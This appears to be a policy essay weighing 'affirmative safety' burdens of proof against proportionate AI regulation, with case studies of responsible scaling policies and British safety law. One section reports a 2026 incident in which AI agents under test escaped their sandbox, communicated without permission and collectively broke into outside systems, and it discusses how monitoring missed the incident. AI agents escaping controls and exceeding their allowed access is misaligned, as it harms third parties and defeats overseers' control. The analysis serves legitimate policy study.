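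Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began at Ditchley, met in Venice in September 2024 and produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They proposed limited testing for models below certain "early-warning" levels of capability. Above those levels, a developer would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case" before release, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or deployment.

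The Venice participants asked for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. This would be hard to do because AI scientists disagree deeply about how dangerous advanced systems are. A regulator could not poll the whole scientific community, so in practice the independent experts would decide, and their decision would depend heavily on who chose them.

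IDAIS went further than the earlier texts on international measures. Its participants wanted states to develop ways to check each other's safety claims, and suggested that market access could depend on meeting global standards. They also wanted monitoring after release, including automatic checks that could shut a model down if the assumptions of its safety case no longer held.

### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

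A responsible scaling policy is a company's own published rule requiring stronger safeguards when its models reach stated levels of capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and ARC Evals promoted the general idea the same month. Anthropic (2026) later described the principle as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone create dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

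Weeks later, Miotti and Wasil criticized these policies for treating a model as safe until an evaluation shows that it has dangerous capabilities, which they said was the opposite of the rule in other high-risk industries. They also quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who said the name sounded as though it came from the lobbying firm that coined "clean coal".

They also had practical objections. Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, and the company could abandon it if it judged that a competitor was creating an unacceptably high risk. Anthropic had not worked out which safeguards the most powerful systems would need. No set of tests could cover every dangerous ability, since people often discover new abilities long after a model's release.

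Miotti and Wasil overstated one of their objections when they wrote that the policies did not require a company to specify whether it would pause after finding a dangerous capability. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

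Anthropic's original policy therefore changed the default at a threshold. Below it, development went ahead unless tests revealed a dangerous capability, while above it, development waited until the safeguards were ready. The critics' complaint is strongest when test results leave doubt about which side of the threshold a model is on.

That situation later arose. Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution. The critics had feared that it would treat doubt as a reason to release without further protection. It did not, but no outside body could have made it choose caution.

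Anthropic defends its policy by pointing to what a voluntary rule can do before any law exists. The company hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says the principles behind these frameworks helped shape early laws in California, New York and the European Union.

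Some supporters of affirmative safety saw the policies as a useful step. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies for detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, to cover the period before regulation. The Venice participants said their proposal built on responsible scaling policies. Miotti and Wasil, however, feared that governments would endorse voluntary measures and stop there.

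Anthropic's description of the new laws gives some support to that fear. According to Anthropic, the laws require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This is a much weaker duty than having to prove safety to a regulator before release.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version and dropped the promise to pause. The news site Firstpost cited a statement to Business Insider in which the company said it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when development ran ahead of its safety measures. The company blamed stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation.

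In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

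Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own higher standards alone. The research organisation RAND had found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intention of the policy.

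The new version sets public goals that Anthropic says it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review it in some circumstances. Its models did not yet require that review at the time of the change.

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The revision supports Miotti and Wasil's objection about enforcement, since a company that writes its own rule can remove the part it finds most burdensome. By 26 May 2026 Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

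The same document makes recommendations for the whole industry that come close to affirmative safety. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic says a frontier developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow or will not become significantly more likely. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Anthropic does not say what should happen to a model whose developer fails to persuade them.

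The company now recommends for everyone much of what its critics demanded in 2023 on the burden of proof, but it will not bind itself to those recommendations unless it can be confident that its competitors are following them too.

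## The case for making developers show safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which places the burden of proof on frontier developers, gathers most of the advocates' arguments into one paragraph on safety cases. Some of these arguments support making the developer produce the evidence, an idea NTIA accepted in 2024 without requiring proof before release. Others support delaying a system when the evidence is inconclusive, and these are the ones an opponent of affirmative safety mainly has to answer.

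### Developers know more than regulators

A developer knows which data it used to train a model, which tests it ran and what its staff noticed during development. A regulator starts without this information, and Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether governments can quickly build the expertise to test frontier models reliably. If the duty to produce evidence should fall on whoever can produce it most easily, it should fall on the developer.

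This reasoning applies only to the burden of production. A regulator could demand every test record and still have to prove danger before it blocked a release. AI companies now propose roughly that arrangement. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI each sent to California's governor in October 2026. Both companies support independent evaluation. Anthropic would give the evaluators access to developers' most powerful models and internal information, and would pay them from a state-run fund. If the evaluators confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, the state's attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model temporarily.

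Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a release if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Under either proposal, the developer gives evaluators access, but the release goes ahead unless someone else proves that the model is dangerous.

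Inside access would put the evaluators in roughly the Schaffers' position and considerably weaken the argument from information. Part of the argument would still hold, because evaluators can inspect only evidence that exists, and a developer that never ran an expensive experiment has no results to disclose.

### Irreversible harm

A company that holds back a safe model can release it later, but a company that releases a dangerous one may be unable to reverse the harm, for instance if the system escapes human control. If more evidence is coming, waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when the model is probably safe.

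MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give this argument a mathematical form in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time and damages every sector using the new technology, in proportion to how powerful that technology has become. Some of those sectors can't switch back to the old one. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

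A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss. In the simple case where the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are a sector's output under the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain what a sector loses if it can't switch back, which is the old technology's future output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future.

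Acemoglu and Lensman put illustrative numbers into the model. They start with a 20 per cent probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The probability of disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and about 3 per cent after 40. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

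If the technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, because of the last term in the brackets. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, dividing by *ρ* − *g*ₙ multiplies lasting damage by about 71 in the slower-growth case and by 500 in the faster one. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison.

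Several assumptions push these results towards caution. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nothing is lost by waiting at first. By the formula above, no sector should adopt it for about 18 years in the slower case or about nine in the faster one. Nobody in the model can prevent misuse, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented it. Where damage is small compared with a sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret its conclusions carefully.

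The most contestable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how widely it uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans examines what happens if regulators learn from real-world use instead. Faster adoption is then generally better, because it reveals harms sooner and lets regulators react.

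Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A hospital can discover that a diagnostic tool misses some tumours by using it on a few wards and checking the results. It would be far too dangerous to learn by experience whether a model helps terrorists start a pandemic. Gans's objection is therefore strong for harms that are frequent, visible and limited, and weak for the catastrophes that most concern advocates of affirmative safety. Releasing a model in stages would allow some learning from use with less risk, but only for dangers that show up on a small scale first.

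The model also includes no burden of proof. Its planner waits to see what happens, and developers cannot shorten the wait by offering evidence. Firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The remedies are taxes or a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may adopt the technology when they choose while the others wait until a set date. Affirmative safety would replace the date with a requirement for evidence. That could be an improvement if good evidence is obtainable, since a safe system could be used without waiting decades to see whether harm occurs.

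### Clean tests and hidden dangers

Bengio and colleagues write that evaluations "can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out". A model that does not show an ability in the laboratory may show it in a slightly different setting, or after somebody improves it. Advocates conclude that a lack of bad results should not be enough for a developer to proceed.

Wasil and colleagues support this with the physicist Richard Feynman's remarks on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found erosion in the shuttle that the design did not predict, and earlier flights had survived it. Feynman wrote that their survival did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless the engineers completely understood the problem. AI developers understand their systems less well than rocket engineers understand rockets, so past success gives them less reason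 for confidence.

The 3/*n* rule used earlier shows how little a clean test record can establish. A model that fails at a rate *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, still 300 times the limit of one in 100,000 in the earlier example.

Suppose now that releasing a model would benefit society by $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Release breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent ($10 billion divided by $10 trillion). Suppose also, for simplicity, that each test simulates the whole release, so that the failure rate in testing equals the chance of catastrophe.

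The model passes 1,000 tests, but its true chance of causing a catastrophe could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3 per cent. Releasing it would lose society about $20 billion on average if the chance is close to 0.3 per cent, while holding it back forever would waste $10 billion if the chance is zero. A regulator can't show that the chance is above 0.1 per cent, and the developer can't show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below that. Whether the model is released therefore depends on which of them has to prove their case.

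The amount of testing a developer needs depends heavily on the required level of confidence. A thousand clean tests give about 63 per cent confidence that the chance of failure is below 0.1 per cent, which would be enough if the developer only had to show that release was more likely than not to be worthwhile. At 95 per cent confidence, it would need 3,000 clean tests.

A judge could instead average over all the possible failure rates, but would need some belief before testing about how likely each rate is. If the judge starts by treating every rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, the average after 1,000 clean tests is one in 1,002, almost exactly the break-even point. The decision to release the model would therefore depend on whether the judge began by thinking it was probably harmless or had strong reasons to fear it.

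The assumed benefit and loss matter just as much. If the benefit were $100 billion, release would break even at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 1,000 clean tests would easily satisfy a strict regulator. If the loss were $100 trillion, the developer would need 30,000 clean tests. The calculation also treats a certain loss of $10 billion as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion, but most people would pay extra to avoid the risk of the larger loss.

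The assumption that each test simulates the whole release favors the developer. A real test usually covers one attempt to misuse a model, and the public may make millions of attempts. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a million attempts would produce about ten successes, although most of these would probably not end in catastrophe. Tests may also fail to resemble real use, or several may fail for the same hidden reason. However, a developer that has to run 2,000 more tests loses only the benefits from the period of delay, not the whole $10 billion. Opponents put the losses from delay much higher than in this example.

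The objection that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban has some force, since developers can't rule out danger by testing. A rule that required a tiny failure rate and accepted only test results would in effect be a ban. But developers can also offer other evidence, for example that a model can't reach the internet or lacks a basic skill that an attack would require. Bengio and colleagues recommend large safety margins, which could shrink as evaluations improve, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also recommends setting thresholds with a margin for uncertainty. A margin helps with known weaknesses in a test, but nobody can calculate how wide it must be to cover an ability that the testers never thought of.

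### Incentives for safety research

Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and they want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Affirmative safety would give companies a commercial reason to do so. If a model would earn its developer $6 billion a year, safety evidence that brought the release forward by two months would be worth about $1 billion.

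Making developers pay for the harm they cause creates this incentive for ordinary accidents, but works less well for catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its owners would lose no more from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from any other harm that bankrupted it. Bengio and colleagues want both liability and safety cases, and hope that together they would encourage investment in safety.

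A burden of proof could also discourage companies from building useful things. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Gans attributes the fall to legal uncertainty. A developer can plan to produce the evidence it needs if the standard is clear, but may decide that the research is not worth the money if the standard is vague. The incentive argument therefore depends on a regulator that can say fairly precisely what would persuade it, and nobody has yet managed this for the most capable models.

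The incentive also rewards whatever persuades the judge, so if a polished document would work as well as a real improvement in safety, some companies will pay for the document, or "paper safety". An expert regulator would reduce this problem, but Bengio and colleagues argue for putting the burden on developers partly because they doubt that governments will have enough expertise.

### A demand that grows with capability

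People disagree about how quickly AI will advance, and laws take years to write. Bengio and colleagues think that putting the burden of proof on developers suits this situation because it is easier to show that a system is safe when it can do little. A company with a simple translation model could show that the model can't plan a cyberattack and then proceed. The task would stay easy for most developers if progress were slow and become harder if it were fast, without any need for a new law. Someone who expects little from AI can therefore accept the rule without giving up much, since they would expect it to rarely stop anything.

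The shift from easy to hard cases may be abrupt, however, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. A developer can make the case for a weak system by showing that it can't do much harm, but for a strong one it has to show that the system will behave well. That requires a different kind of evidence, which the developer may have to find within months. The rule doesn't need to be revised for stronger systems, but researchers still have to develop the methods for meeting it.

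If developers must provide stronger evidence of safety for more capable systems, the systems with the greatest potential benefits face the strictest requirements. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the stricter requirements are justified if large damages grow along with the benefits, but not if the damages stay small. Advocates and opponents of affirmative safety often disagree about which case describes AI, even when they agree about how capable the systems will be.

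### Precedents in other industries

Advocates point out that companies in many dangerous industries already have to show that their products are safe. Bengio and colleagues cite safety cases in aviation, medical devices and defence software. Wasil and colleagues add electrical equipment, where the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, calls for estimates of how often a hazardous failure will occur and how bad it would be. They also note that regulators often ask for positive evidence of safety even for ordinary consumer goods such as infant cribs. It seems strange to ask less of a technology whose own developers say it could be catastrophic.

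*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, compares AI with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. It notes that the Pentagon stations staff inside its contractors' factories, while AI companies mostly oversee themselves. Under the proposal, government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, and independent examiners would check that companies used them. This is a weaker duty than affirmative safety, because a company could comply by installing the listed safeguards without showing that the remaining risk was acceptable.

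Most software reaches the public without proof that it is safe, so an opponent can ask why AI should be treated more like a nuclear reactor than a word processor. Precedent alone can't answer this, because the right comparison depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the point in dispute.

The industries with the strictest rules also tend to have well-understood products. An aircraft designer can measure how metal weakens under repeated stress and calculate a safe life for a wing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI is different, since it can act on its own, improve suddenly and work against the people controlling it. Those differences increase the possible harm and make safety harder to prove. Precedent from other industries is therefore good evidence that requiring developers to show safety can work in general, but weak evidence that today's AI developers could do it.

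### The 2026 agent incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the controls on a test at OpenAI and broke into outside computers. Agents are systems that can pursue a task over many steps using software tools, and the test measured how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also reached systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

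OpenAI staff had warnings about the company's agents and let the work continue. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios reports that on 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the security team closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the evaluations resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

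This is direct evidence that at one leading company, OpenAI, activity went ahead by default when the signs were ambiguous. OpenAI now thinks some of those signs should have triggered an earlier response. Feynman's warning applies closely, because the unexpected behaviour had caused no disaster in May or June and staff did not yet understand what it meant. OpenAI has since reversed this default for its most severe alerts.

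The incident also supports requiring developers to show safety at an earlier stage than release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a rule requiring approval before sale would not have applied to it.

It is much less clear that affirmative safety would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A developer asked to show safety in advance would probably have offered that environment as evidence, and a regulator might well have accepted it.

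OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. A safety case has to explain how the developer would notice a failure, so a good reviewer might also have found this gap by asking which activities the monitors covered.

This incident somewhat qualifies the argument that developers hold the information. OpenAI had the records, but the people who handled the security problem in July did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. A burden of proof might have forced someone to assemble what the company knew, but until someone did, the company could not have used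 that knowledge to meet the burden.

The agents also broke the 3/*n* rule's assumption that tests are independent. They should have worked separately, but about 1,200 of them shared discoveries and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). If one agent's success can help the others, a thousand tests provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests would.

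Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, investigated with two METR staff members. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked, how much damage was done or how good its remedies were. The investigation therefore independently supports the numbers of agents, but the claim about what better monitoring would have caught comes only from OpenAI.

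The incident is weak evidence that released models are dangerous. The agents worked under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One event also can't establish how often such incidents happen, since nobody outside the companies knows how many similar evaluations ended without one. The harm was also not the irreversible kind that advocates fear. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

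People who favour learning from experience can therefore also claim some support, since OpenAI discovered a serious weakness and the harm was bearable. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably does what its developers intend. For that run, OpenAI adopted the default that advocates of affirmative safety want, but it alone decided how much evidence would be enough.

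## The case for rules in proportion to risk

Supporters of rules in proportion to risk accept much of the case for affirmative safety. They think a dangerous system deserves closer scrutiny than a harmless one, and many would require AI companies to test their models and keep records. But before a regulator demands proof of safety, they want to know how much harm the demand would prevent and what it would cost.

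Supporters of proportionate rules argue that a regulator should focus on the greatest expected harms, match each company's duties to the risk it creates, and justify every burden it imposes. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-1,000 chance of losing £10 million counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing £100,000.

Supporters' practical argument is that agencies have limited staff. Suppose an agency has 100 reviewers and must approve 10,000 AI systems a year. Each system would get about two days of one reviewer's time, and a chatbot that recommends recipes would get as much attention as a model that might help someone make a weapon. If the agency reviewed only the 20 most dangerous systems, it could assign five reviewers to each for a whole year.

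### How regulators rank risks

*Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how agencies regulate in proportion to risk. Most agencies have more rules than they can enforce in every firm, so a risk-based regulator starts with the dangers it wants to control. It sets its objectives and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then estimates how likely each firm is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and uses the resulting scores to decide where to send its inspectors.

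A regulator can sometimes reduce risk more by targeting a firm with a lower risk score. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies, Millco, with 80 units of risk, and Scatterco, with 90. Spending £5,000 on Millco would cut its risk to 20 units, because it has a single site and cooperative managers. The same money would cut Scatterco's risk only to 70. A regulator that always pursued the largest risk would choose Scatterco and reduce risk by a third as much.

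This example is a modest argument against concentrating all AI regulation on frontier models, since cheap checks on hiring software might prevent more harm for the money. But the regulator would need to know how much its intervention reduces the risk. Black and Baldwin think a regulator may be able to calculate this for common workplace dangers, but probably not for rare and unusual ones.

British financial regulation shows how a scoring system can miss a catastrophe. Before the crisis of 2007–9, the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, had fifteen risk categories. Yet financial regulators commonly assumed that they could protect the system by checking that each bank was stable. Baldwin and Black (2016) explain in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that they did not recognise the danger from the connections between banks. Putting the burden of proof on the banks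 might not have helped, because financial economists generally shared the regulators' assumption.

Baldwin and Black also stress that ranking risks is a political choice. Somebody has to decide how bad a wrongful arrest is compared with a small chance of a pandemic, even if the resulting score looks like a measurement.

### Costs, benefits and the British test

British workplace law sets companies' duties in proportion to risk. Like the offshore operators described earlier, an employer generally has to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, and may omit a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending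 it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive believes that the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion a company should accept between the cost of a safety measure and its benefit. But it has no formula for this and says the courts have given little guidance. The disproportion test comes from a 1949 injury claim against the National Coal Board and is older than the current legislation, according to SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*.

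Suppose that a safeguard for an AI model costs £20 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe, from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000. Its expected benefit is £10 million a year, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. The British test would probably require it, because a cost of twice the expected benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate for a danger of that size.

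HSE also expects more rigorous arguments from companies that start with greater risks, and it may reject a safety case if the design leaves too much risk. It does not take a company's ability to pay into account, so under this approach a struggling AI start-up could not justify omitting a safeguard by saying that only its richer rivals could afford it.

The same law puts part of the burden of proof on the company. If prosecutors charge an employer with failing to do what was reasonably practicable, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In February 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused on the grounds that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their legal duty, according to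 Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975).

Britain has kept this arrangement despite pressure to lighten regulation. In 2011 the government asked Ragnar Löfstedt to look for ways to reduce the burden on business. In *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, he found no general case for radical change and wrote that the regulations place responsibility primarily on those who create the risks.

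### The weight of a duty and the burden of proof

How heavy a duty is and who bears the burden of proof are separate choices, and existing law contains every combination.

| | The company bears the burden | The regulator bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| **Light duty** | Ordinary workplace hazards in Britain: following accepted good practice is usually enough, but in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more | Most consumer software: the seller needs no proof of safety before release, and the authorities must show that it broke the law |
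| **Heavy duty** | Offshore installations in Britain: the operator writes a full safety case and waits for the regulator to accept it | American cars: the maker must meet detailed standards but can sell without approval, and the regulator must find a defect before it seeks a recall |

Affirmative safety would put frontier AI developers in the same position as offshore operators. Someone who wants rules in proportion to risk could still support it if it covered few enough systems. Suppose a full safety case costs £20 million. Requiring one for each of 20 frontier models would cost £400 million, which is small compared with the damage that advocates fear. Extending the requirement to 10,000 AI products would cost £200 billion, mostly for products that could do little harm.

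Wasil and colleagues limit their proposal to advanced systems that could endanger society as a whole. The Zero Trust framework is harder to defend as proportionate because it would make companies prove that a much wider range of AI products is not harmful. Its authors could reply that the evidence required would vary by product, so the maker of a simple tool need not bear a frontier developer's costs.

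Proportionate rules can also impose heavy duties while leaving the burden of proof with the government, as Anthropic's proposed federal bill, described earlier, does. The EU's AI Act, a prominent example of proportion in AI law, sorts systems into risk classes and makes developers of some systems show that they comply before sale.

### The NIST framework and affirmative safety

The AI Risk Management Framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps organisations think about the risks of their AI systems and describes the qualities a system should have, such as safety, security, fairness and reliability. Wasil and colleagues compare it with their own proposal, and the differences are relevant to most of the choices a regulator would have to make.

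| | NIST framework | Affirmative safety |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Acceptable level of risk | None set | A threshold for each category of danger, set by a regulator |
| Systems covered | AI of many kinds, including small models and low-impact uses | Only advanced, high-risk AI |
| Who judges | The organisation that chooses to use the framework | The regulator |
| When work should stop | When the risk is unacceptable, for example because catastrophic risks are present | When the developer has not shown that the risk is below the threshold |

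The framework is broad enough for both a hospital with a small diagnostic model and a frontier developer to use, each doing as much as its own risks seem to justify. This helps keep safety work in proportion to risk. But each organisation also decides what its risks justify. A developer eager to release a model can conclude that the risk is tolerable, because the framework sets no numerical limit on risk.

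The last row matters most for a poorly understood model. Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with NIST that development should cease while catastrophic risks are present. But under the NIST framework, someone has to conclude that such a risk is present before work stops. Under affirmative safety, work would stop because the developer could not show that the risk was low enough.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts could use NIST's voluntary recommendations to decide whether an AI company was negligent. Courts can find a company negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution, even if few companies take it. In 1932, for example, a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

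Negligence law gives companies a reason to follow the framework, and Kierans and colleagues want to strengthen it by, for example, requiring companies to record how they weighed one risk against another. But courts usually hear negligence claims after someone has been harmed. That is an acceptable way to set standards for tugboats, but a poor one for a danger that might kill millions of people the first time.

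### How much evidence a new rule needs

A legislature also has to decide how much evidence it needs before it makes a rule. Like a regulator judging a single model, it risks acting too early or waiting too long, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma."

Many people who favour rules in proportion to risk want strong evidence before strong rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced AI, because they saw little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties and feared that the bill would harm American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

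In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wanted policymakers to meet a high standard of evidence before adopting any "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to keep its existing rules until people understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. By his argument, a chatbot that repeats what any search engine can find would not justify a new law.

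This position puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule. A legislature that accepts it has to find evidence of danger before it can require developers to show evidence of safety. If the evidence of danger is inconclusive, the law fails and AI development continues as before.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, partly because the available evidence is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have legal reasons not to write down dangers, since a plaintiff can use an engineer's worried email in court. Researchers find it easier to measure a model's score on a test than its effect on society, and technology companies employ or fund many of them.

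Casper and colleagues also cite the history of tobacco, where a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the Bommasani article's authors had industry affiliations that it did not list. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

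The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because doctors had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, while evidence about the worst dangers from AI is much thinner. Someone can therefore ask for more evidence about AI in good faith. An author's links to industry are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

Some of the 2024 claims about missing evidence look weaker now. Several AI companies have since reported that they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers. However, nobody has observed AI causing mass casualties, which was the harm at issue in the Lofgren letter.

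Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient limits what a manufacturer may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, and the equivalent for food is a requirement to print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

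Casper and colleagues list 15 suitable measures. Governments could protect whistleblowers and require frontier developers to register their models, report on internal and independent risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding of these measures. American states have since passed transparency laws that impose some similar duties.

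Another objection is that paperwork will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, but say lawmakers would then be acting on what they had learned. This answer is good but incomplete, because lawmakers may also misread the information or extend a rule simply because an agency already exists to enforce it.

Under affirmative safety, the duty to test a model and explain the results is a process rule, which the argument for gathering evidence directly supports. The power to hold back a model when the results are inconclusive is a substantive rule, so it must also be justified by the size of the possible harm. Krueger, who co-wrote *Affirmative safety* with Wasil and colleagues, evidently sees no conflict between the two positions.

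More documents do not always give a regulator better information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work on "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of what they submit to gain control over a regulator's decisions. A safety case of several thousand pages could have the same effect on a regulator with few experts.

### Catastrophes without reliable probabilities

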